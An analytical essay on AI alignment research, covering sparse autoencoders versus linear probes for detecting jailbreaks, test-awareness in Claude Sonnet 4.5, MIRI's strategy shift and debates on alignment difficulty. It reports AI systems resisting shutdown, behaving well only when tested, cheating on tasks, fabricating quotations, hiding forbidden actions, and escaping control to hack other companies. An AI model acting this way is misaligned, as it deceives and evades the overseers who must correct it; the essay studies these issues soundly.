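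They also replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. If the model's prediction error is normally 2.0, rises to 12.0 when they replace the activations with zeros, and is 2.3 with the reconstruction, the SAE has recovered 97% of the difference. However, Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, warned that adding one of the best SAEs to a single layer usually made a model predict text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that this seemed true, although it was difficult to convert the error into computing power. He thought nobody knew how to evaluate SAEs, but guessed they could still be useful.

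Later work confirmed that a good reconstruction can be misleading. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7–9% of the true features.

Researchers also asked an AI model to describe each feature and then predict from the description when the feature would be active. The average accuracy of these predictions can mislead too, because it counts every feature equally. An SAE could score well with thousands of simple features that each detect one pair of words, even if a few incomprehensible features did most of the reconstruction.

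### A test against a simple baseline

In an early progress update, Google DeepMind said its interpretability team's two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and to do more basic research on them. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, then tested whether they helped with a task that people outside interpretability cared about.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported results for detectors they had trained to recognize users' harmful intentions. The training set had 4,046 prompts, some harmful and some harmless. To many of the harmful prompts they added "jailbreaks", text intended to trick the model into complying. Some harmless prompts looked dangerous, such as a request to count the words in a harmful instruction. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that the detectors had not seen.

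The baseline was a linear probe, one of the simplest possible detectors, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The team expected the probe to do well on familiar kinds of prompts but hoped that a detector using only a few SAE features would do better on new ones, because it would have fewer chances to learn irrelevant patterns.

Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

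| Detector | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the model's activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower |
| The same, after extra SAE training on chats | 0.002 lower | 0.039 lower |
| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |
| One SAE feature | Much worse | Worse, though close in some cases after the extra training |

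A drop of 0.048 means the detector puts about one pair in 20 in the wrong order instead of about one in 1,000. The SAE had discarded information the simple probe needed. The few-feature detectors also did worse on new prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

Smith and colleagues were not sure why. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case even a perfect SAE would not find one. Or the concept may exist and the SAE may have failed to learn it, which better training could fix.

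The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing misleading clues in the data. One feature separated the two groups of prompts well because it detected question marks, and only the harmless prompts included questions. The team removed this clue and others like it, which probably made the linear probe more reliable. The comparison was therefore slightly unfair to SAEs, although the team thought it could have found the same clues without them.

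### Promising results that disappeared

The team said its own experiment would not have been enough to make it change direction. But other groups had also found that SAEs did poorly at detecting concepts, removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) tested SAEs in several situations where they should have had an advantage, and a standard statistical method did better on average in each.

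The researchers also found surprisingly few earlier negative results. The studies that favoured SAEs had each examined one example in detail, and some had used weaker baselines than others. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* admits that "we really wanted SAEs to win!" and describes how promising results had repeatedly misled the researchers too, until they looked harder for a good baseline and the advantage vanished.

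The researchers wanted the method to succeed, but they still looked for evidence against it and published what they found. DeepMind's team likewise announced that it would put less work into SAEs, which it had spent much of the previous year developing. The team still thought SAEs were useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, but it also thought the field had probably invested too much in them.

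### Partial explanations and proxy tasks

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, went further and dropped the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. The team had found progress disappointing, and SAEs' reconstruction errors showed no sign of going away. Models had also become harder to explain because they now reasoned at length and used other software. In a conversation with Wiblin that July, Nanda had already given up hope of a full explanation and wanted a partial one that other safety methods could supplement.

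The team now starts with a goal that would make advanced AI safer and chooses a "proxy task", a measurable version of the goal that researchers can attempt on today's models. For example, one group can train a model to have a hidden goal, and another can try to discover it. Researchers try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only if those fail. Researchers who prefer to explore without a task should set a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then find a task that tests what they have learned.

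Researchers investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The behaviour looked like an attempt at self-preservation. They didn't need to examine the model's internals to explain it, because the model's written reasoning showed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

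The team had changed its view of how tractable one approach was, but not of interpretability as a whole. It still considered better methods tractable and a high priority, and said it couldn't rule out a full explanation with more time and investment. But it thought an extra researcher would probably achieve more with proxy tasks.

### Anthropic's target for 2027

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more hopeful. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025, he announced a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in AI models by 2027. He thought extremely capable AI might arrive by 2026 or 2027, so the date partly reflected when people would need the tools, as did OpenAI's deadline for its Superalignment team.

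Finding a model's faults doesn't require a full explanation of the model, but success is hard to measure. If researchers plant 20 faults in a model and auditors find 16, the detection rate is 80%. Nobody has a complete list of the faults that arise on their own, so nobody can calculate this rate for a model a company is about to release.

Interpretability exposed a serious problem before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to Google DeepMind, the model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a pattern linked to this recognition by comparing the model's activations on two contrasting prompts. When the team subtracted this pattern from the activations as the model ran, the rate of misbehaviour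 rose to about 8%.

Without this check, Anthropic might have trusted a test result that was far too reassuring. But the method only partly suppressed the recognition, so 8% may not be the model's true rate either. The team was also investigating a specific suspicion, which is easier than searching for unknown faults. And SAEs did no better than the pattern from one pair of prompts, despite all the work put into them.

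Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities as well. It used to concentrate on understanding networks fully, but Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team had spent the past year moving towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that doesn't show up in a model's written reasoning and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research.

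Lindsey mostly cites need as the reason for the change. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so reading that reasoning may catch less. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and Anthropic wants to know why. An overconfident team might have kept to its original plan. But a team with accurate beliefs could also postpone a promising long-term project during an emergency, so this change is weaker evidence than DeepMind's that researchers had overrated the chance of a full explanation.

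Researchers keep developing new tools. Anthropic's Jacobian lens estimates which words a model's internal activations are pushing it towards, by measuring how small changes in those activations affect its output. Writing in *Circuits Updates* in October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. It is not yet clear whether such tools will meet Amodei's target by the end of 2027.

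### The case for continuing

Some researchers think that practical tests lead the field away from understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods require more resources than methods that ignore a model's insides, yet have to beat them on the same tests, so only work that improves the score survives. This argument is related to a wider complaint that safety researchers choose problems because they are easy. DeepMind acknowledges part of this danger, noting that a lie detector could do perfectly on a test in which models write "I should lie now" but miss a model that lies without writing this down.

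A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that the most important discoveries rarely have a predictable use. Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would change the world. These examples are selective, because we don't remember the many theorists whose work led nowhere. But DeepMind gives a more recent example from Lindsey's group, which spent a month or two exploring what makes up a chatbot's "assistant" character. It eventually found a pattern of activations for the character, which suggested ways to make models harder to jailbreak. If the group had demanded a measurable task from the start, it might have found nothing.

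The strongest new argument for full understanding is that individual neurons may be interpretable. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, had seemed interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change in its size or training data, 99–100% of them were easy to interpret. If other networks are like this, researchers can study neurons directly, without SAEs.

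In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a Goodfire technical paper, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested one language model by keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the parts of each layer that they studied. The model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 models, measuring how many neurons each needed to keep the rise in error to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed for each word fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron is readable, people would have far more of them to read in a larger model.

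*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by Anthropic research fellows, found further support for studying neurons. It examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Neurons can still respond to different things at different times, but this causes less confusion than mixing unrelated concepts at the same time would.

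SAEs also have defenders. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts that larger SAEs find the same common features as smaller ones and add rarer ones. This held for SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. If the theory is right, DeepMind's SAEs may have missed harmful intent partly because it was rare in their training data, and larger SAEs could do better. However, the paper tested models that represent the meaning of text, not chatbots. In June's *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) still called SAEs a valuable tool and were developing a new version.

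### Less investment or earlier tests?

DeepMind's team thinks it made "significant tactical errors" with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* was published, the team learned little about whether SAEs could explain a model, because it measured reconstruction instead of usefulness. This is a criticism of the lack of tests, but starting the work may still have been sensible.

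A hypothetical example shows how optimism could delay a test. Suppose developing a method takes 10 researcher-years and success would be worth 50 researcher-years. The project is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 20%. Testing the method early against a simple baseline takes one researcher-year. A good method passes this test 80% of the time, and a bad one passes 20% of the time.

| Team's estimate of the chance of success | Estimate after a failed test | Expected gain without the test | Expected gain with the test |
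|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4% | −2.5 | 2.1 |
| 25% | 8% | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 60% | 27% | 20 | 19 |

The team that starts at 60% would still be above 20% after a failed test. It would continue whatever the result, so the test looks like a waste of a year. If the true chance is 25%, the team is right to want the project but loses an average of three researcher-years by skipping the test. The team that starts at 15% should reject the project if no test is possible, but it should try the method if a test is available.

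Given these numbers, a calibrated field would have started work on SAEs, compared them with linear probes early, and cut its investment if they failed. It would have spent less in the end because of these tests, without having to be pessimistic at the start. A few researchers could reasonably have continued even then, since a field can benefit from a stubborn minority.

Real tests in early 2024 would have been less decisive than the one in the example. SAEs were smaller and cruder then, so their supporters could fairly have blamed a failure on poor training. A single test might also have measured the wrong ability, and researchers who tested only detection would have undervalued SAEs. SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent, which researchers already knew how to look for, but they have helped uncover things that nobody had specified in advance, including hidden goals.

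The history of research on neurons is a warning against giving up too quickly. If Cammarata is right, researchers spent years building tools to avoid a problem caused mostly by the design of one early image model. Their pessimism about neurons would have wasted more effort than their optimism about SAEs, because it was part of the reason they needed SAEs.

The renewed work on neurons has at least included comparisons with other methods sooner than the work on SAEs did. Shone and Dunlap published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, which tests neurons against other methods, on the same day as their case for studying neurons. DeepMind published its comparable test of SAEs about a year and a half after *Towards Monosemanticity*. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained tools, and neurons helped an auditor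 find hidden behaviour. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

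## Stopping alignment research because it looks too hard or too easy

Interpretability teams changed their methods when progress disappointed them, but kept doing safety research. Others have cut back on alignment research or left it, for opposite reasons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to study alignment, decided that the problem was too hard to solve in time. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at Redwood Research and FAR.AI, left his job in December 2025 because he thought current methods would probably be enough. Either belief could justify stopping, because extra research usually achieves most when the chance of success is neither very low nor very high, but the two beliefs can't both be right.

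### How MIRI lost hope in its research

In MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, chief executive Malo Bourgon described the institute's history. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He later decided he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and pursue goals. In 2017 it moved its main effort to a new programme involving much more engineering.

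At the end of 2020, Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, wrote that this programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. MIRI continued both lines of research on a smaller scale while it looked for better plans, but found none it trusted. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced a new strategy of "death with dignity", ostensibly as an April Fool's joke. He wrote that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

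MIRI thought that the whole field, including its own staff, had made little progress compared with what was needed. It thought most other researchers were working on side issues or assuming the central difficulties away. It also thought little time was left. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers forecast when artificial general intelligence (roughly, an AI system that can match people at most kinds of thinking) would arrive, and the median answer was in nine years.

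Soares had been gloomy for much longer than that. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he stopped saving for retirement because he expects AI to kill everyone, and that he thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. If he stopped saving around 2016, he did so before MIRI started its 2017 programme, so expecting a bad outcome evidently didn't keep him from starting ambitious research. He gave the research up when he lost hope that more of it would help, which is a belief about tractability.

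### Why a campaign that will probably fail can be the better choice

MIRI also changed course because political action had become a more promising alternative. ChatGPT had made the public and politicians more willing to discuss human extinction. At a US Senate forum on AI that Bourgon attended in 2023, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI had not expected this much interest. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI or, failing that, to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later.

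Bourgon wrote that such efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work. This can be a sensible reason to campaign. Suppose alignment has a 2% chance of success if companies keep racing and a 50% chance after a long international pause, and that the chance of a pause is 5%. A team that raises the 2% to 3% adds about one percentage point to the overall chance of success. If the team instead raises the chance of a pause from 5% to 10%, it adds 2.4 points, even though a pause would still be unlikely.

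Now suppose alignment has a 40% chance of success without a pause. A pause then makes much less difference, so the same campaign adds only half a percentage point and research is the better choice. MIRI's decision therefore depends heavily on how hard it thinks alignment is.

People who are more hopeful about the research can also favour regulation. According to Transformer, AI professor Stuart Russell told an interviewer in December 2025 that safe AI was possible, but that companies would not achieve it without regulation because they need to make their systems "millions of times safer".

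Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic than the example suggests, because they don't think today's researchers should attempt alignment even during a pause. They would first make people more intelligent, for example by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to these smarter people. In a footnote to the update, one person at MIRI who disagreed with the new priorities argued that research was what MIRI did best, and that technical work on safety standards would do more to persuade government advisers and AI companies than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

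### What replaced the research

A member of MIRI's communications team told the forum user Roko that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". It had created a Technical Governance Team and was doing some work in Washington. In *The Problem*, an introduction to the risk of extinction, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) said they expected that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, but thought that a sufficiently aggressive response from governments could prevent this.

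Yudkowsky and Soares made the same case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller in September 2025. In an anniversary review, *One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) noted that a congressman had held the book up in Congress, and they gave away 1,000 electronic copies because "we need all hands on deck". Sales and attention show that the book reached people, but not how much more likely a pause has become.

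The change may also have discouraged other researchers. One commenter on the strategy update predicted that MIRI would have little political influence but would succeed at "dissuading people from doing technical research". A commenter on a later post, *The Field of AI Alignment*, thought that when MIRI essentially declared defeat, many people concluded that any approach resembling agent foundations was doomed. The commenter considered the broad goals of agent foundations essential to any serious attempt at alignment.

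If MIRI's pessimism led other researchers to give up, it did the same damage as pessimism does in Zollman's model of research groups, where a method gets no more tests once everyone has dropped it. Researchers who trusted MIRI's judgement had some reason to follow it, since MIRI knew the work best. But someone who leaves a field because another group has lost hope adds no evidence. If ten people leave for that reason, it may look as though eleven separate attempts have failed.

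### Has the field moved too far towards campaigning?

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks it has. In *Against SURA* (2026), he describes two plans. The first is a global pause, ideally for decades. The second is a fallback in case the race continues, in which the leading companies that care about alignment use their lead to work on it at the last possible moment, when they have very capable AI systems to help. Until about 2023, most people in AI safety thought a pause was unlikely and prepared for the fallback. Alexander approves of the later move towards campaigning for a pause, but says that newer members of the community don't know the fallback was ever an option and older ones treat it as discredited.

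Alexander mainly argues against the view that companies and researchers who care about alignment should stop and raise awareness, even if they expect others to carry on without them. In the example above, a 10% chance of a pause leaves a 90% chance that the race continues, and nobody would have prepared for it.

A pessimist about current methods can still think they are worth improving. Halberstadt (2026), in *Why I support prosaic alignment*, doesn't expect today's techniques to work on a superintelligence that has repeatedly improved itself. But he points out that AI aligned only with such techniques solved the Riemann hypothesis without doing much harm. He thinks that if there is no pause, people will probably survive only by getting a later model to solve alignment. Current techniques would then have to keep that model trustworthy just long enough to do the work. Meanwhile, he wants theorists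 to break alignment down into mathematical questions that they could give to such a model.

Halberstadt's proposal is close to Leike's plan for an automated alignment researcher, although Halberstadt thinks the underlying problem is very hard. It has the same weakness, because people would still have to recognise a wrong answer. Halberstadt also rejects the hope that companies would slow down if alignment researchers stopped helping them. He expects the companies to find superficial fixes that seem to work and then fail disastrously in unfamiliar situations.

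Seth Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated the same choice in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* They exchanged drafts privately until neither wanted further changes, and their positions moved much closer together.

### Looking where the light is

MIRI complained that most researchers avoid the central difficulties of alignment. Alignment researcher John Wentworth tried to explain why in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

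Part of his explanation doesn't depend on anyone deceiving themselves. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months studying how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows when people can't check its answers. She correctly sees that she is making no progress and leaves for policy work. Bob studies debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him.

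Over time this can change a whole field. Suppose 100 people start on a hard problem and 100 on an easy one, and each year 60% of those on the hard problem leave, compared with 10% of those on the easy one. After three years, about 6 people remain on the hard problem and 73 on the easy one. More than 90% of the remaining researchers work on the easy problem, even if all 200 thought the hard one mattered more.

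Wentworth thinks motivated reasoning makes this worse. Another imaginary newcomer, Carol, realises that a capable system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She can't see how to begin on that problem, so she returns to an easier one and only afterwards finds a reason why it is useful. The head of an AI company can choose between theories in a similar way. If one safety expert says that alignment is incompatible with racing and another's view can be stretched to allow racing, the second expert's view is likely to shape the company's official strategy.

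Wentworth assumed that most of the field works on the wrong problems and referred readers to other essays for the argument. One reviewer of the post replied that much of what Wentworth criticised is "actually correct prioritization by tractability", though the reviewer agreed that AI companies have incentives to think alignment is easy. Researchers also get feedback when they work on problems where they can test their ideas. In a passage that Transformer quotes, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests alignment methods, wrote that deliberately creating misaligned models is powerful because it gives researchers "a testing ground for iteration". Without a way to test her ideas, Alice might not be able to tell good ones from bad ones.

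The drunk in the joke knows that his keys are in the park, but if he were unsure, searching under the streetlight could be the better choice. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that they are under the light, where he would find them nine times in ten, and a 90% chance that they are in the dark park, where he would find them one time in twenty. Searching under the light would succeed 9% of the time and searching the park 4.5%. The light remains the better choice as long as the chance that the keys are there is above about 5%.

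The disagreement is therefore partly about whether results from today's models have any real chance of applying to superhuman ones, and partly about how well people can search in the dark. Wentworth says that some people, especially physicists, do make progress on the hard problems, and he wants the field to recruit people at roughly the level of a postdoctoral physicist. If such a person could find the keys one time in five when they are in the park, searching there would succeed 18% of the time, and she should search there instead of under the light. The best place to search may differ from one researcher to another, which is a reason to fund both kinds of work.

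### The case that alignment will happen by default

In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), Garriga-Alonso concluded that much of the field was no longer needed. He said he was "fairly convinced" of this, though not certain, and invited people to attack his argument.

An older worry was that training AI systems to maximise a reward would give them goals that people don't share. Garriga-Alonso observed that companies were using more and more of this training, yet their models were getting better at doing what developers intended. He thinks models learn what people consider good and bad from the huge amount of human writing in their early training, and that later training easily steers them towards the good.

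He cited several experiments to support this. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had a model play a stock trader under pressure who receives an inside tip. The model sometimes made the illegal trade, but Garriga-Alonso thought it had inferred that its managers wanted it to. The rate fell to almost 0% when the instructions strongly discouraged misbehaviour and rose to almost 100% when they strongly encouraged it. In another study, Cundy and Gleave reduced a model's rate of lying from 25% to 5% by using a simple lie detector in training. Garriga-Alonso also pointed out that researchers could read models' written reasoning and had never seen a model scheming to take over the world.

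The trading experiment suggests that clear instructions are enough, but commenters gave counterexamples. One cited Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on 35% of impossible programming tasks even when the prompt asked it to report the problem instead. Another shared a conversation in which ChatGPT invented quotations from a document. Garriga-Alonso tried the document himself and said the failure had changed his mind a little.

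He told Hubinger, whose *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) argues that aligning future models will be much harder, that Anthropic's researchers should continue and that the world would be in terrible shape if everyone quit. But he thought the present level of effort was enough and that additional researchers could do more good elsewhere, for example by working to end factory farming, protect AI systems that might be able to suffer, or prevent anyone from seizing power permanently.

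### One chance or many

Garriga-Alonso's forecast depends on people being able to correct their mistakes. He argues that no new model will suddenly become powerful enough to overrule everyone, because new models are expensive, improve slowly during training and have so far been only modestly better than earlier ones. Developers can therefore learn from each failure, and each aligned model can help them align its slightly more capable successor.

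In a recorded debate, a critic named Simon replied that there may be only one chance to align a sufficiently powerful system, and that current methods are too weak to do it. A model could behave well in every test and still have slightly different values from ours. The difference would matter only once the model could act on those values, and by then people might not be able to correct it.

Smooth progress reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. If companies build 20 generations of models, and each has a 1% chance of a serious flaw that nobody notices, there is an 18% chance that at least one generation has such a flaw. The flaw may do little harm if developers can find and repair it a generation later. But a flawed model that helps train its successor could pass the flaw on and help hide it.

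Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) defend the more hopeful view in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They expect AI systems to spend a long time between being harmless and being able to defeat everyone. They compare this stage to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They argue that people could observe and fix problems during that period, much as companies made planes and cars safer through successive designs.

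The events of 2026 partly support both sides. According to the anniversary review, AI agents at OpenAI began breaking loose in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. They worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. Garriga-Alonso had expected failures, and these didn't end in catastrophe, so people still had a chance to learn from them. But people had to notice the failures first, and outsiders had to be told about them. OpenAI didn't tell the public until the end of July, and by August it was clear that the incidents had been much worse than its first account implied.

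### Dalrymple's revised estimate

David Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. Taking the middle of each range, his odds of extinction fell from about 9:11 to about 7:100. To justify such a large change, his new evidence had to be about 12 times more likely if humanity will survive than if it won't. Leike's increase in confidence from 60% to 85% required a ratio of only 3.8.

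Transformer reports two of Dalrymple's reasons. Current models were more aligned than he had anticipated, and he was hopeful about using weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones. The first reason is strong evidence only if models that will later become dangerous would usually have behaved worse by now. If such models would behave well until they were far more capable, today's good behaviour is weak evidence, as the shuttle's 24 safe flights were. Monitoring is a better reason if it keeps working when the stronger model is superhuman, which nobody has been able to test. Greenblatt told Transformer that early versions of monitoring had worked better than he expected, but warned that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability.

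Dalrymple's estimate of extinction risk assumes no further progress on alignment, so it is also the most that such progress could reduce the risk. That maximum was 45 percentage points under his old estimate and is 6.5 under his new one. Someone who shares the new estimate has less reason to choose alignment over other work, though few other causes offer even a small chance of preventing human extinction.

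### Can evidence count against pessimism?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they begin by saying that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. So they have a reason to want pessimism to be wrong. They object that Yudkowsky and Soares make predictions only about future superintelligence, so no observation of today's models could prove them wrong.

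Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly behaviour is weak evidence about a model's motives because developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same about anyone. A coworker who brings homemade biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but we have no reason to believe that without specific evidence of a plot.

Commenters answered that a logical argument can justify concern before the danger is visible. If a model would deceive its trainers only once it was clever enough to succeed, less capable models could not show the deception. When researchers produce this behaviour in an experiment, critics often dismiss the experiment as artificial.

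This answer is reasonable, but if pessimists who use it count bad behaviour by AI models as evidence for their theory, they must count good behaviour in the same situations as evidence against it. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of blackmail, cheating and flattery by AI models as "just what" their theory predicts. Suppose someone gives their theory a 50% chance of being true, and expects to see such behaviour with 80% probability if it is true and 40% if it is false. Seeing the behaviour should raise the theory's probability from 50% to 67%, and not seeing it should lower the probability from 50% to 25%.

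The same rule applies to Garriga-Alonso. If he counts a model's honest reasoning as evidence of alignment, he can't explain every case of cheating as a misunderstanding about what the user wanted.

MIRI's leaders have changed their minds several times. They abandoned the assumption that intelligence brings morality, gave up on their own research programme, and became more hopeful about politics when people listened to them. They have been less clear about what would make them more hopeful about alignment. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026), which reassesses another of Yudkowsky's 2022 essays, complained that Yudkowsky was pessimistic about every technical approach but had not spelled out the intuitions that made him so confident.

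### Incentives to worry and incentives to relax

Self-interest can make people pessimistic too. Garriga-Alonso warned that people who work on a problem "have an incentive to make it seem bigger", because it makes them feel important and keeps their jobs secure. MIRI raises money from people who fear AI, so it would have trouble fundraising if it announced that alignment was easy. People at AI companies have the opposite incentive, since they can build and sell powerful models more comfortably if they believe alignment is easy.

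Neither MIRI nor Garriga-Alonso fits the simplest version of this account. MIRI announced that its main research programme had failed, which a charity seeking donations for research would normally avoid doing. Garriga-Alonso gave up a job in the field he thought was overstaffed. These actions are better evidence of sincerity than words alone. But a sincere belief can still come from motivated reasoning. A frustrated researcher can use the belief that nothing will work as an excuse to stop, and someone who has been afraid for years can find relief in believing that everything will be fine.

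There may also be social pressure to stay worried. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, a forum post, describes a safety researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default. When he told people this, they asked whether he was really more than 99% sure, and whether he should keep working on it anyway because of the remaining 1%. The post raises the concern that such reactions make it hard for people in the field to change their minds. A commenter replied that the researcher's view is a minority opinion and that nobody knows how hard alignment is. This is a second-hand story about one person, so it can't show how common such pressure is.

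The question his colleagues asked would keep almost anyone in the field whatever the evidence, because few people can rule out a 1% chance of disaster. It also leaves out what else he could work on. If alignment is 99% likely to succeed anyway, more research can add at most one percentage point to the chance of a good future. If there is a 10% chance that a small group will use obedient AI to seize permanent power, reducing that risk by a fifth would add two percentage points.

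## Anthropic's beliefs about difficulty and its decisions to train and release

MIRI's leaders and Garriga-Alonso each formed a view of how hard alignment is and changed their work to fit it. Anthropic has tried to plan for several levels of difficulty. It also trains and sells some of the world's most capable AI models, so if its beliefs are wrong, many people outside the company could be affected.

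### Three scenarios and five levels

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described three kinds of scenario. In optimistic scenarios, existing methods such as training on human feedback are largely enough, and the main dangers are misuse and disruption to society. In intermediate scenarios, AI could cause a catastrophe, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic said that in that case it would collect evidence that safety methods don't work and "sound the alarm".

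Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic and leads its interpretability research, drew a chart with five levels of difficulty. Anthropic has not published a release rule for each level, but its scenarios suggest the following.

| Olah's level | What alignment would take | What this implies for training and release |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Little more than present methods | Release after ordinary tests and guard mainly against misuse |
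| Steam engine | Years of trial, failure and repair | Release in small steps and fix faults as they appear |
| Apollo | A huge planned effort, like the Moon landings | Hold back any model too capable for the available safety methods |
| P versus NP | Breakthroughs on the scale of a famous unsolved question in computer science | Stop building more capable models while research continues |
| Impossible | Nothing would work | Never build very capable models |

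Even the easier levels of difficulty could be dangerous. Engineers improved the steam engine partly by learning from boilers that exploded. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that companies could fail in obvious ways even if alignment is easy, and gives an off-the-cuff estimate of a 10% chance of extinction in that case. A commenter replied that Olah's chart, read charitably, already includes such failures in the difficulty.

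A company that doesn't know how difficult AI safety will be can't plan only for the most likely scenario. For example, it might give the optimistic scenarios a 50% chance, the intermediate ones 40% and the pessimistic ones 10%. If releasing a very capable model would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 0.1%, 5% or 50% respectively, the overall risk is about 7%. Five of those percentage points come from the pessimistic scenarios, which the company considers least likely.

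Extra research effort probably achieves the most in the intermediate scenarios, as Anthropic has said. The company can therefore sensibly design its research for those scenarios while making its release decisions with the pessimistic ones in mind.

Good behaviour by today's models may not reveal which scenario is real. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Suppose the company starts by giving 30% probability to the optimistic scenarios, where alignment is easy, 50% to the intermediate ones, and 20% to the pessimistic ones, where alignment is hopeless. Suppose also that early models have a 90% chance of behaving well in the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios, but only a 45% chance in the intermediate ones, where problems show up sooner. If the models do behave well, the company should raise its probability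 for the optimistic scenarios to 40% and for the pessimistic ones to 27%, and lower it for the intermediate ones to 33%.

### From a commitment to a judgement

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it should act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence that it wasn't. It also planned to commit publicly not to develop models beyond a certain capability unless it could meet safety standards.

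The third and current version of Anthropic's safety policy is looser. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, says it abandons commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally when the company can't give enough assurance about the risks. He also says a separate compliance framework has no binding rules on internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists both criticisms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. The company has also argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take its place.

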